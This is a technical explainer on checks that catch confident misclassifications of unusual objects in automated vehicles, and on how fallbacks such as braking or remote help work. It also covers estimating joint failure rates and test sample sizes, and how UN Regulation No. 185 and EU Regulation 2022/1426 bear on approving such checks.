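Some unfamiliar inputs make no difference to the driving task. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unfamiliar but does not affect whether the robot will hit something.

Their method uses a VAE to redraw the camera image as several familiar-looking ones, and a second network predicts the time to collision for each. The robot asks for help if

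$$\mu - \beta\sigma < 2 \text{ seconds}$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ is the spread and $\beta$ sets the level of caution. If the redrawn images differ only in the colour of the ceiling, the predictions agree and the robot drives on.

They tested this on recordings from a small remote-controlled car in an unfamiliar building, assuming that human help always prevents a crash:

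| Trigger for asking for help | Crashes averted at 50% autonomous driving | Crashes averted at 90% autonomous driving |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable image | 23.6% | 7.6% |
| Predicted collision, one network | 85.3% | 50.7% |
| Predicted collision, several networks | 89.6% | 65.2% |
| Predicted collision, several networks and redrawn images | 91.4% | 64.0% |

Asking for help at random half the time would avert about half the crashes, so asking when an image was improbable worked worse than asking at random. Most of the improvement came from predicting collisions. Redrawing the images added little, and at 90% it slightly reduced the result.

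On a road, the equivalent test is whether a different label would change the car's path or speed. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) applies a related idea by giving the planner hypothetical objects to find out where a detection would matter. On 155 simulated routes that required braking, this method produced the fewest unnecessary hard brakings and the fewest missed brakings of the methods compared. The experiment did not measure overall safety.

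### What the car can do after an alarm

The table assumes a speed of 120 km/h, a planner and lidar that update ten times a second, and the Uber test car's braking limits:

| Response | Time needed | New hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the object as a generic obstacle | One planning cycle, about 0.1 s | The planner may predict its motion badly, for instance by assuming it is stationary |
| Widen the uncertainty passed to the planner | One planning cycle, about 0.1 s | So many paths look blocked that the car hesitates or stops |
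| Consult lidar or radar geometry | About 0.1 s per scan | Few or filtered reflections make a real obstacle look like empty road |
| Slow gently to 80 km/h at 2 m/s² | 5.6 s and 154 m | Traffic behind closes in |
| Ask a remote assistant | Depends on the service; a ten-second reply takes 333 m | The car drives on without an answer, or gets a wrong one |
| Stop with full braking | 5.5 s and 102 m | A rear-end crash, or a stationary car in a traffic lane |

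A remote assistant is therefore too slow to be the first response to an obstacle on a motorway, but could help a car that has already stopped. Geometry can be used to confirm that something solid is in the lane without identifying it, which is enough to reject the label "road" for an overturned trailer. It is less reliable for distinguishing a moose from a pedestrian.

Hard braking endangers the car behind. Suppose that car follows one second back at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 7 m/s², the second hits the first at a relative speed of about 38 km/h. If the first car slows at 2 m/s² instead, the driver behind has about ten more seconds after reacting to match its speed.

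NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers 347 reports of trucks that allegedly braked for no visible obstacle. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. The investigation was still open, so the causes had not been established.

Teslas in driver-assistance modes braked more gently, typically losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) in one to three seconds. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 vehicles with reports of this braking but identifies no collisions. Drivers could override the braking with the accelerator, a safeguard that a driverless car lacks. Some of the data coincided with Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which is weak evidence that a second type of sensor prevents false braking.

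A fallback can also be unsafe itself. Sinha and colleagues point out that a drone that lands whenever its vision fails may come down on a road. They restrict the normal flight plan so that the drone can always reach a safe landing place using only measurements that do not depend on the vision network. A car could similarly stay within reach of a hard shoulder where there is one.

### Monitors in the driving loop

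Few tests include both the monitor and the vehicle's response. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) reports that its monitors detected unfamiliar scenes and disagreements between perception models, but it had not yet validated the automatic switch to a fallback.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) tested complete systems in a driving simulator with unusual scenarios. When one monitor slowed the car because a driving network was uncertain which path to choose, the share of routes completed successfully fell from 63.8% to 46.3%. The uncertainty was about the path rather than an object's label, but the result shows that slowing down whenever the network is uncertain can make a system worse.

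*AutoAgent0* itself adds three safeguards to the driving network, with these cumulative results:

| Version | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With rules that reject unsafe paths | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With a corrected list of objects as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With a search for another way past as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |

Rejecting unsafe paths prevented most collisions but often left the car with no option except braking. Correcting the list of objects, partly by comparing camera and lidar, improved both outcomes. The correction also used a vision-language model and extra detectors, so lidar may account for only part of the improvement. When the car was allowed to manoeuvre past obstacles, it completed more routes but had more collisions than when it braked. The recorded runs show that a warning can be too brief to trigger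 an intervention.

Language models can also choose the fallback. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes one such system, AESOP. *AutoAgent0* adapted AESOP to its simulator, where success fell from 63.8% to 48.8%, possibly because AESOP intervened too often.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculate when acting on an alarm is worthwhile. For robot arms that stop and start again, even a detector that caught every failure immediately could afford false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. A simplified version of their formula for driving is

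$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{dB}{C}$$

where $f^*$ is the highest worthwhile false-alarm rate per approach to an object, $p$ the share of approaches with a dangerous wrong label, $d$ the share of those that the check catches in time, $B$ the harm a correct alarm prevents and $C$ the harm a false one causes. If $p$ is one in 100,000, $d$ is 80% and $B$ is 1,000 times $C$, then $f^*$ is 0.8%. A response that does a tenth of the harm but prevents the same crashes raises it to 8%.

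This favours a staged response. For the overturned trailer, the car could keep the object in the planner's list as a generic obstacle after the first alarm and check the lidar data. If it starts slowing at 2 m/s² half a second after sensing the trailer at 180 m, it has about 3.0 seconds before it must brake fully, instead of 2.0. If the alarm proves false at that point, the car will have slowed by 18 km/h, about as much as in the milder Tesla complaints.

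## Estimating how often network and check fail together

A threshold set on normal driving limits false alarms. To claim that a vehicle is safe enough, a developer also has to estimate how often someone will be badly hurt because the network confidently mislabeled an unusual object and the check accepted the label.

### From test results to a rate per hour

The hazard rate is a product of four factors:

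$$\lambda = r \times P(C) \times P(M \mid C) \times P(S \mid C, M)$$

Here $r$ is the number of encounters with unusual objects per hour, $C$ a confident misclassification, $M$ a miss by the check and $S$ severe harm. All the figures in this example are invented:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Encounters with unusual objects | 0.001 per hour |
| Chance that the network is confidently wrong | 0.05 |
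| Chance that the check misses the error | 0.1 |
| Chance that a missed error causes severe harm | 0.02 |
| Hazard rate | 0.0000001 per hour, or one in ten million |

If the check instead misses half of the objects that the network gets wrong, the hazard rate is five times higher, or one in two million per hour.

ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking down, contains a similar calculation in an annex. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, explain how it works. The developer starts with an acceptable rate of harm and divides it by the probabilities of the later steps, which gives an acceptable rate $R$ for the hazardous behaviour itself. To support that rate with confidence $\alpha$, the vehicle has to drive without showing the behaviour for

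$$\tau = \frac{-\ln(1-\alpha)}{R}$$

If one case of severe harm in ten million hours is acceptable and 2% of missed errors cause such harm, $R$ is one missed error in 200,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 600,000 hours of testing without a missed error. Testing for severe harm directly would take 30 million hours, so testing for missed errors instead reduces the testing time by a factor of 50 if the 2% figure is right.

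Putze and colleagues find three faults in the annex. First, it makes each probability depend only on the previous step, when it should depend on all the earlier ones. For example, a trailer labelled "road" and a moose labelled "pedestrian" are both missed errors, but the car may hit the trailer at full speed and will probably brake for the moose. Second, the annex leaves out the sum over all the ways the same harm can happen. Third, it treats some probabilities as known from field data, although they depend on the vehicle. A car that uses motorways more often, for example, has more lorries in front of it.

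### Why separately measured rates cannot be multiplied

Suppose one test shows that the network confidently mislabels 5% of unusual objects, and another shows that the check accepts 10% of unusual objects. Multiplying the two gives 0.5%, which is the joint failure rate only if the failures are independent. In general, the joint rate is 5% times the share of confidently mislabeled objects that the check accepts, and neither test measures that share.

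Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats two safeguards. Besides features, the network and the check may share training data, so the same gap or wrong label can cause errors in both. They may also share a camera, in which case darkness or a dirty lens affects both.

Even a shared condition is enough. In this invented example, half of the encounters happen at night, and the two failures are independent by day and independent at night:

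| | Network confidently wrong | Check accepts the object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Night | 9% | 18% | 1.62% |
| All encounters | 5% | 10% | 0.82% |

Joint failures are 64% more common than the overall rates suggest, because both failures are concentrated at night.

For failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with correlation $\rho$, the chance that both fail is

$$P(\text{both}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

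If the network and the check have failure rates of 5% and 10%, a correlation of 0.31 between their failures makes joint failures five times as common as they would be if the failures were independent. The effect is larger for rarer failures. If each fails once in 10,000 encounters, independent failures would coincide once in 100 million encounters, while failures with a correlation of 0.01 would coincide about once in a million.

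Real networks have shown much higher correlations. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*) trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and CIFAR-10 photographs. The correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.71 on letters and 0.73 on photographs. Training them on separate data lowered it to 0.58 and 0.66. Changing the architecture or the way the starting weights were chosen made almost no difference.

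They also sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. The correlation was at least 0.99 in the most confident group, compared with 0.23 to 0.45 in the least confident one. So when both networks were confident, they made their errors on almost the same images. Some of those images may have had wrong labels in the dataset, which would count as an error for both networks. The second network was also an ordinary classifier, and a check that measures distance may fail on different images. Still, the result suggests that a second network may not catch the first one's most confident errors.

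Showing five networks three-dimensional digits from different angles helped more, giving an average correlation of about 0.25. This supports giving the check its own sensor, although Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their findings do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar. Training the networks to make different errors was less successful. On letters, it reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

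### Measuring the dependence

The most direct method is to run the network and the check on the same objects and count the combinations. These invented counts match the rates of 5% and 10%:

| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network confidently wrong | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Network not confidently wrong | 750 | 8,750 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

If the network and the check failed independently, the top left cell would contain about 50 objects instead of 250. The miss rate needed for the hazard calculation comes from the top row and is 50%.

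A chi-squared test shows whether such a difference could be due to chance. Gottschalk and colleagues used it on their pairs of networks and rejected independence every time. Finding no dependence is much weaker evidence of independence if the sample is small. With 100 objects, the same rates would put two or three in the top left cell instead of zero or one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

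Developers should also count failures separately by light, distance and the network's confidence. If the dependence disappears within each group, as in the day and night example, the shared condition explains it. If that condition is darkness, a better night sensor might help. Developers can also create a common cause, for instance by blurring the camera image, and see whether the network and the check both fail.

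An alarm changes what a moving vehicle does next, so drives with and without the check are hard to compare. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, solved this by replaying drives in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They recorded a neural network driving 2,400 simulated trips without their check, a safety monitor. They then repeated the same actions with the monitor running and let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. This showed which crashes the monitor would have prevented.

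They did this for five stages of the driving network's training. The table compares two of them in the lightest traffic:

| | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of crashes that the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |

Training made the network safer but the whole car slightly less safe, because more of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent. The car with the trained network crashed 0.174 times per km, averaged over four traffic levels. Multiplying the network's crash rate by the monitor's failure rate from before the training would have predicted 0.107, an underestimate of 39%.

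The monitor used lidar and conventional software and shared neither sensors nor training data with the network. Using separate components therefore does not guarantee a constant miss rate. The simulated car performed far worse than any real product, and Terrosi and colleagues say their result proves that the effect exists but does not estimate how common it is.

Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving once that the correlation is low, and then testing the network and the check separately, takes no less data than testing for joint failures. If the acceptable rate of joint failure is $p$ and the two are equally reliable, each may fail at a rate of $\sqrt{p}$, but their correlation must then also be about as small as $\sqrt{p}$. Proving a correlation that low takes roughly $z^2/p$ observations, where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a $p$ of one in a million, that is 3.8 million observations,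 compared with 3.0 million for testing joint failures directly.

Assuming independence is tempting because it would greatly reduce the test data required. Under their most favourable assumptions, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that a direct test of whether perception is safer than human drivers in Germany needs 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two networks with independent failures would cut this to 52 million, but with a correlation of 0.01 the test would need 37 billion.

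### How many objects a test needs

If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Had the true rate been higher, a perfect result would have had less than a 5% chance. Any misses raise the limit:

| Misses | Upper limit with 300 objects | Upper limit with 3,000 objects |
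|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.35% |

These limits have 95% confidence for one factor. If a developer estimates all four factors of the hazard rate from data and multiplies their upper limits, each limit needs 98.75% confidence for the product to have at least 95%. A perfect result then gives an upper limit of about $4.4/n$, or 1.5% with 300 objects.

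Each trial also has to be an object that the network confidently mislabels. If the network does this with 5% of unusual objects, getting 300 trials takes about 6,000 unusual objects. At one encounter per 1,000 hours, that would take six million hours of driving, so developers will almost certainly place objects on test tracks or search for them in recordings. The limit then applies to the mix of objects they chose, which may be easier than the mix found on real roads.

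Many frames of one object are not independent trials, because neighbouring frames are so alike. For $n$ frames with $m$ frames per object and a correlation $\rho$ between frames of the same object, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a developer records ten objects for three seconds each at ten frames per second and sees no misses in the 300 frames. If the correlation between frames of the same object is 0.9, the 300 frames are equivalent to about 11 independent trials. The upper limit on the miss rate is then around 24%, compared with 1% if all the frames were independent.

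Gottschalk and colleagues assume that frames taken ten metres apart have little correlation. That may be reasonable for ordinary driving, where the scene keeps changing, but not for a single obstacle. A car approaching the overturned trailer from 180 m would record 18 such frames, all of the same trailer. Counting each approach as one trial, as in the trailer specification, avoids this problem as long as the approaches involve different trailers and places.

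### Objects nobody listed

A random sample of encounters would include rare kinds of object in the right proportion, so a limit calculated from it would cover them too. A limit calculated from a collection assembled from a list covers only the kinds on that list, so the developer also needs an estimate of how many encounters involve something else.

Statisticians call this share the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the kinds that a sample does not contain. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate it while working on the Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). If $f_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in $n$ encounters, the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is about

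$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

If 60 kinds were each seen exactly once in 400 encounters, the estimated chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind is 60/400, or 15%. This works because each encounter can be treated as a new one and compared with the other 399, and exactly 60 of the 400 are of a kind that doesn't appear among the others. The estimate has a small bias and assumes that encounters are independent draws from a mix that stays the same. It will be too low if the vehicle moves to a new region or a new kind of vehicle goes on sale.

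The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. All moose could be one kind, or "moose from behind at night" could be a kind of its own. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to kinds seen fewer than a chosen number of times. The paper tests this on data from wearable motion sensors and on hospital records, not on driving. In one set of sensor data, splitting 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity produced 78 kinds. With a finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. A developer could make the missing mass look small by merging kinds, so the definition should be fixed before anyone counts.

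The missing mass limits what a clean test on listed objects can support. Suppose 300 listed objects with no misses support a miss rate of 1%, but 15% of encounters involve new kinds. If the network mislabels new and listed kinds equally often, the overall miss rate is

$$0.85 \times 1\% + 0.15 \times m_{\text{new}}$$

where $m_{\text{new}}$ is the miss rate on new kinds. If the check misses half of the new kinds, the overall rate is 8.4%, and if it misses all of them, 15.9%. Testing more listed objects hardly changes this. It is more useful to keep entire kinds out of development and measure the check on those, which gives at least a rough estimate of $m_{\text{new}}$.

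Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, explains why finding and fixing problems one by one may never be enough. Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, imagines two vehicles that each meet a dangerous surprise every million miles (1.6 million km) and drive a billion test miles:

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
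| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | Practically all | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Very long, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

In the second case, a billion miles of testing and about 1,000 fixes make the vehicle only 1% better. This is a heavy tail, in which each kind of event is extremely rare but there are so many kinds that together they make up most of the risk.

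Koopman's figures are hypothetical, and one of the slides has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". A developer can use the Good–Turing estimate to tell the two cases apart from the test log, even though the number of surprises is the same in both. In the first case, almost no kind would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be close to 0%. In the second, nearly every surprise would be the only one of its kind, so the estimate would be about 99%.

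More recently, Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a pedestrian may rest a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, while a construction worker holds a similar sign on a loose pole and will turn it to "slow". A car should stop and then drive on at the fixed sign, but wait at the worker's sign. As with a traffic cone in the middle of a lane, a check based only on appearance could miss the difference. Koopman adds that retraining on a known problem does not always fix it.

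The heavy tail is a reason to have a check, because measuring unfamiliarity doesn't require a list of every surprise. In a 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman concludes that vehicles will need to detect when they are encountering something new. But the later essay calls this problem far from solved, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in these situations. A check reduces the risk from the tail only to the extent that it catches new kinds of object.

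### What a guarantee tested in CARLA covers

A mathematical guarantee would be more convenient than testing on all these objects, but Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe the existing theory as "highly pessimistic", even though detection works reasonably well in practice.

In *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, Prashant and Easwaran (2022) set out to bound the error rate of a check based on a variational autoencoder (VAE). A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate is below $\varepsilon$. They trained the VAE on 1,600 CARLA images of one stretch of road in dry, bright weather. Images counted as unfamiliar if they showed rain, low brightness or a different stretch of road, so the experiment involved no unusual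 objects.

The VAE turns each image into 16 numbers. The check measures how densely 200 familiar images surround that point, and rejects the image if the density is below a threshold set from those same 200 images. To calculate the bound, Prashant and Easwaran drew $N$ random points from the distribution that the VAE had learned and counted the $r$ points that the check rejected. The basic bound is

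$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\left(r + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \sqrt{\ln^2\frac{1}{\delta} + 2r\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}\right)$$

With 100,000 points and a $\delta$ of one in a million, the check rejected 4.30% of the points. The basic formula gives a bound of 4.66%. Prashant and Easwaran report 4.57%, because they first reduce $r$ by 2.75% to allow for points that the check rejected by mistake. In large samples, this reduction can push the bound below the observed rejection rate. With a million points, their adjusted formula gives 4.31%, but the check rejected 4.32%. Their table lists the bound as 4.33%.

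They confirmed the adjusted bound in repeated trials with smaller samples. At a $\delta$ of 5%, for example, the observed share exceeded the bound in 0.4% of 500 trials.

The basic bound guarantees that the check will reject at most a share $\varepsilon$ of points drawn from the VAE's model of familiar data. This is closer to a false-alarm rate than to a miss rate, and it applies to real images only if the model matches them. The paper instead describes $\varepsilon$ as a limit on how often the check mistakes unfamiliar images for familiar ones, although Prashant and Easwaran acknowledge that sampling from the distribution of unfamiliar data is infeasible, and every point they counted came from the VAE's model. The paper does not report how many rainy, dark or relocated images the check wrongly accepted, and a check that accepted all of them could have the same bound.

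## What approval rules and technical standards require

Type approval covers the whole vehicle, so an authority will treat the failure rates of the network and its check as one part of a much larger case. Binding rules determine what the case must contain. Technical standards can help a manufacturer build it, but following one doesn't guarantee approval.

### Who writes the rules and who grants approval

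At the United Nations, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopts vehicle rules, and its working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) drafts those on automated driving. In the EU, the European Commission writes the detailed rules. National approval authorities apply the rules and grant approvals. Technical services, which are outside testing organisations, carry out tests and inspections for the authorities.

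The standards bodies ISO and UL publish documents that a manufacturer can cite as support, but they cannot approve a vehicle type. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer remains responsible for the driving system's safety throughout its life, even after approval.

The main EU rule for driverless vehicles is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Neither its performance requirements nor its provisions on the manufacturer's safety concept mention a generative or closest-match check. CLEPA, which represents Europe's automotive suppliers and helped draft the new UN rules, describes them as "strictly technology-neutral" in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), so they probably don't require such a check either.

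Where the rules prescribe no method, the manufacturer can choose one. An authority could therefore accept a check for confident misclassification as part of a larger safety case. This is an inference from the rules' general wording and does not show that any authority has accepted such a check.

### UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26

WP.29 adopted two related sets of rules on 24 June 2026 because its members work under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which leaves each country to change its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of a GTR. If it decides it cannot adopt the GTR, it tells WP.29 why.

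UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describe the main requirements:

| Element | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run audited processes that cover the driving system's full life cycle |
| Safety case | Show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task |
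| Testing | Combine simulation, track tests and real-world drives |
| Credibility | Show that simulators and other test environments meet set criteria |
| In-service reporting | Monitor the system's performance after deployment and report it |
| Data storage | Equip the vehicle to record safety-relevant data |

The system also has to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, says the draft GTR does not set a single performance figure. In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests (report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

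This approach lets a manufacturer use an unusual component such as a generative check. The manufacturer also has to propose and defend a performance target for the check, because the rules don't specify a miss rate to meet.

The assessor can then choose confirmatory tests based on the manufacturer's safety claims, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a proposal to explain paragraph 8.3.3.1 of the draft regulation. These tests can take place within the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it, and some can be virtual. If a manufacturer claims that its check catches overturned trailers, the assessor could reasonably ask for a test with one.

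In September 2026 the UK listed mismatches between the requirements in sections 6 and 7 of Regulation No. 185 and the assessment provisions in section 8. According to GlobalAutoRegs, some requirements have no specific assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. Until WP.29 resolves these mismatches, two authorities could ask for different evidence on the same point.

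**Entry into force.** Regulation No. 185 will be adopted and take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a notification dated 30 July 2026. In early December 2026 the regulation is still a draft under the treaty, and no authority can yet grant an approval under it. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the June vote, while CLEPA expected late 2026 or early 2027.

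GRVA submitted a guidance and interpretation document for both sets of rules in November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers the structure of a safety case and the evidence for each requirement, and an earlier draft also contained thresholds for deciding which events to report and a framework for judging simulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 as the possible adoption date. Regulation No. 185 may therefore take effect about two months before WP.29 agrees on how to interpret it.

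**In-service reporting.** The European Commission has presented research on safety performance indicators, which measure how safely a system drives after deployment. Some record harm, such as crashes, and others record warning signs, such as near misses. In data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88.3%, compared with 83.2% for time to collision.

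Neither indicator measures whether the vehicle recognised an object correctly. The number of labels a check rejects per hour could serve as another warning sign, but it would not reveal wrong labels that the check accepts. A manufacturer would have to find those another way, for instance by having people review recordings.

**Planned changes.** WP.29's drafting group foresees at least two rounds of amendments to both sets of rules, with final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It is still undecided whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle. The UK and its approval authority see a benefit in not repeating the same assessment for each vehicle type, but warn that companies might withhold information from one another. This could include the perception network's training data, which the vehicle manufacturer needs to tell which objects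 are out-of-distribution when checking for confident misclassification.

### What the EU regulation covers

Regulation 2022/1426 applies to three uses of driverless vehicles: travel within a predefined area, travel on a fixed route between hubs, and automated valet parking. The overturned-trailer specification is relevant only if the area or route includes a motorway.

The regulation defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise without a system fault, such as those caused by "false/missed detection". The definition doesn't mention wrong labels, but the regulation elsewhere treats recognising and classifying objects as part of the driving task. A confident misclassification therefore appears to be an operational safety problem.

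Annex II requires the system to detect relevant objects, such as debris and lost cargo, and respond appropriately. The example scenarios in Annex III include animals standing in the lane or moving into it. A manufacturer would find it hard to argue that a moose was unforeseeable where moose live near the route. But the Annex II requirement concerns the vehicle's response, so a wrong label that doesn't affect the response may not breach it.

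Several more specific provisions could apply to a check. The last column below is inference, not regulatory text:

| Provision in Annex III | What it requires | Possible relevance to a check |
|---|---|---|
| Part 2, 3.4.6 | The manufacturer reports changes to sensors or their installation, and the authority assesses them | A new camera can change the check's scores |
| Part 2, 3.5.3.2 | If a backup or diverse system takes over after a fault, the manufacturer explains any "built-in checking features" and the resulting limits of effectiveness | This is the closest wording to a check, but it concerns faults, and a misclassification can occur without one |
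| Part 2, 3.5.5.2 | The authority inspects test plans, results and acceptance criteria, and may assess how well the tests cover the possible situations | Coverage could include kinds of unusual object |
| Part 2, 3.5.5.3 | The safety analysis covers risks from "wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment" | The analysis should include confident misclassifications, whether or not the vehicle has a check |
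| Part 2, 4.1.2.1 | The authority tests scenarios that are critical for detecting and responding to objects, such as an object that is difficult to detect | The authority could choose an unusual object |

The authority spot-checks the manufacturer's analysis rather than repeating all of it, to establish that the argument is logical and that the vehicle implements it. The manufacturer may keep confidential analysis on its own premises, but must open it for inspection and preserve it for ten years after production ends. This could let an assessor examine a misclassification check's stored examples without the manufacturer handing them over.

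The manufacturer also needs a safety management system certificate, which is valid for at most three years. Since 2026 the manufacturer has also had to ensure that every organisation involved in developing the driving system meets most of the same process requirements. These organisations presumably include a supplier that developed a check, but it is less clear whether they include the publisher of a general pretrained network such as DINOv2.

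### The figure of one death in ten million hours

Annex II requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. A footnote gives $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation, or one per ten million hours, as an "indicative" figure for market introduction. The Commission based it on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars.

The figure still applies because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which led to the consolidated version of 24 March 2026, amends other parts of the regulation but not Annex II.

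The figure covers deaths from all causes while the driving system operates, not failures of a single component, so it is easy to misapply. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day covers 3.65 million hours a year, so the figure corresponds to one death about every 2.7 years. In the earlier invented example, confident misclassifications that the check missed caused severe harm once in ten million hours. If each case killed one person, this hazard alone would use up the whole allowance. The footnote gives no method for dividing the figure among hazards.

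A manufacturer may use another metric or method if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

The manufacturer has to show that the driving system poses no more risk than manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Suppose a driverless shuttle has far fewer rear-end crashes than human drivers but hits more animals because it mislabels them. It could be safer overall and still fail the scenario requirement, if animals on the road are a relevant scenario for its route. This requirement makes it harder to dismiss unusual objects as a small share of total risk, although the manufacturer has some influence over how finely the scenarios are divided.

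### What the EU tests can reveal

The authority carries out or witnesses physical tests and can choose the combination of speed, target and other conditions. Two of the tests roughly correspond to the two errors a check can make. In one, the vehicle must avoid objects it cannot safely drive over, such as a dustbin, a fallen bicycle or a fallen traffic sign. In the other, it must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for an object it can drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

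The first test can expose a miss and the second a false alarm, but neither separates the check's performance from that of the rest of the vehicle. A vehicle may stop for a dustbin because its lidar detected something solid, even if the network mislabelled the dustbin and the check accepted the label. Conversely, "traffic sign" is the right label for the fallen traffic sign, so a check on the label should accept it, but the vehicle still has to stop. Passing a few tests is also little evidence of how often a check misses other objects.

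The tests must also confirm that the vehicle doesn't disrupt traffic, for instance by stopping so often that it blocks a lane. A manufacturer therefore can't make a check acceptable just by setting a very strict threshold and stopping at every alarm.

The time available to decide also depends on the type of response. A minimal risk manoeuvre, the regulation's term for bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, should normally use a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². With the Uber test car's rate of brake build-up, such a stop from 120 km/h takes about 152 m. A car that senses the overturned trailer at 180 m and has to stop 10 m short of it would have about half a second to decide, compared with 2.0 seconds for full braking. The regulation also requires emergency braking or steering to avoid foreseeable collisions, so a manufacturer has to plan which alarms lead to which response.

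Simulation can extend these tests to situations that are difficult to stage, but it cannot replace the required physical tests. The manufacturer has to show that the simulator is valid for the scenario and that its results agree with physical tests. When a check is tested in simulation, agreement on braking distances would not be enough, because the simulated images also have to produce realistic suspicion scores. A trailer might get a high score only because the simulator rendered it poorly.

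The data the vehicle must record are less helpful for studying a misclassification check. The regulation lists events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres, minimal risk manoeuvres and system failures, along with the reason where appropriate. It doesn't list object labels, confidence scores or rejected labels. If an alarm only makes the planner treat an object as a generic obstacle, the vehicle may not have to record anything. A manufacturer that wants to find misclassifications the check missed will need a more detailed log than the regulation requires.

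### New tests for parking

The 2026 amendment mainly concerns automated valet parking. It removes the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year for this use, but not for the other two uses. In return, it adds performance requirements and tests.

One of these tests, "special objects", comes close to the problem that this kind of check addresses. The tester places objects in the vehicle's path that are chosen to exploit the sensors' limitations, such as objects with a very uniform surface, weak contrast with the background or unusual reflectivity. On a motorway, a pale trailer against a pale sky would be an example. The vehicle has to compensate for those limitations.

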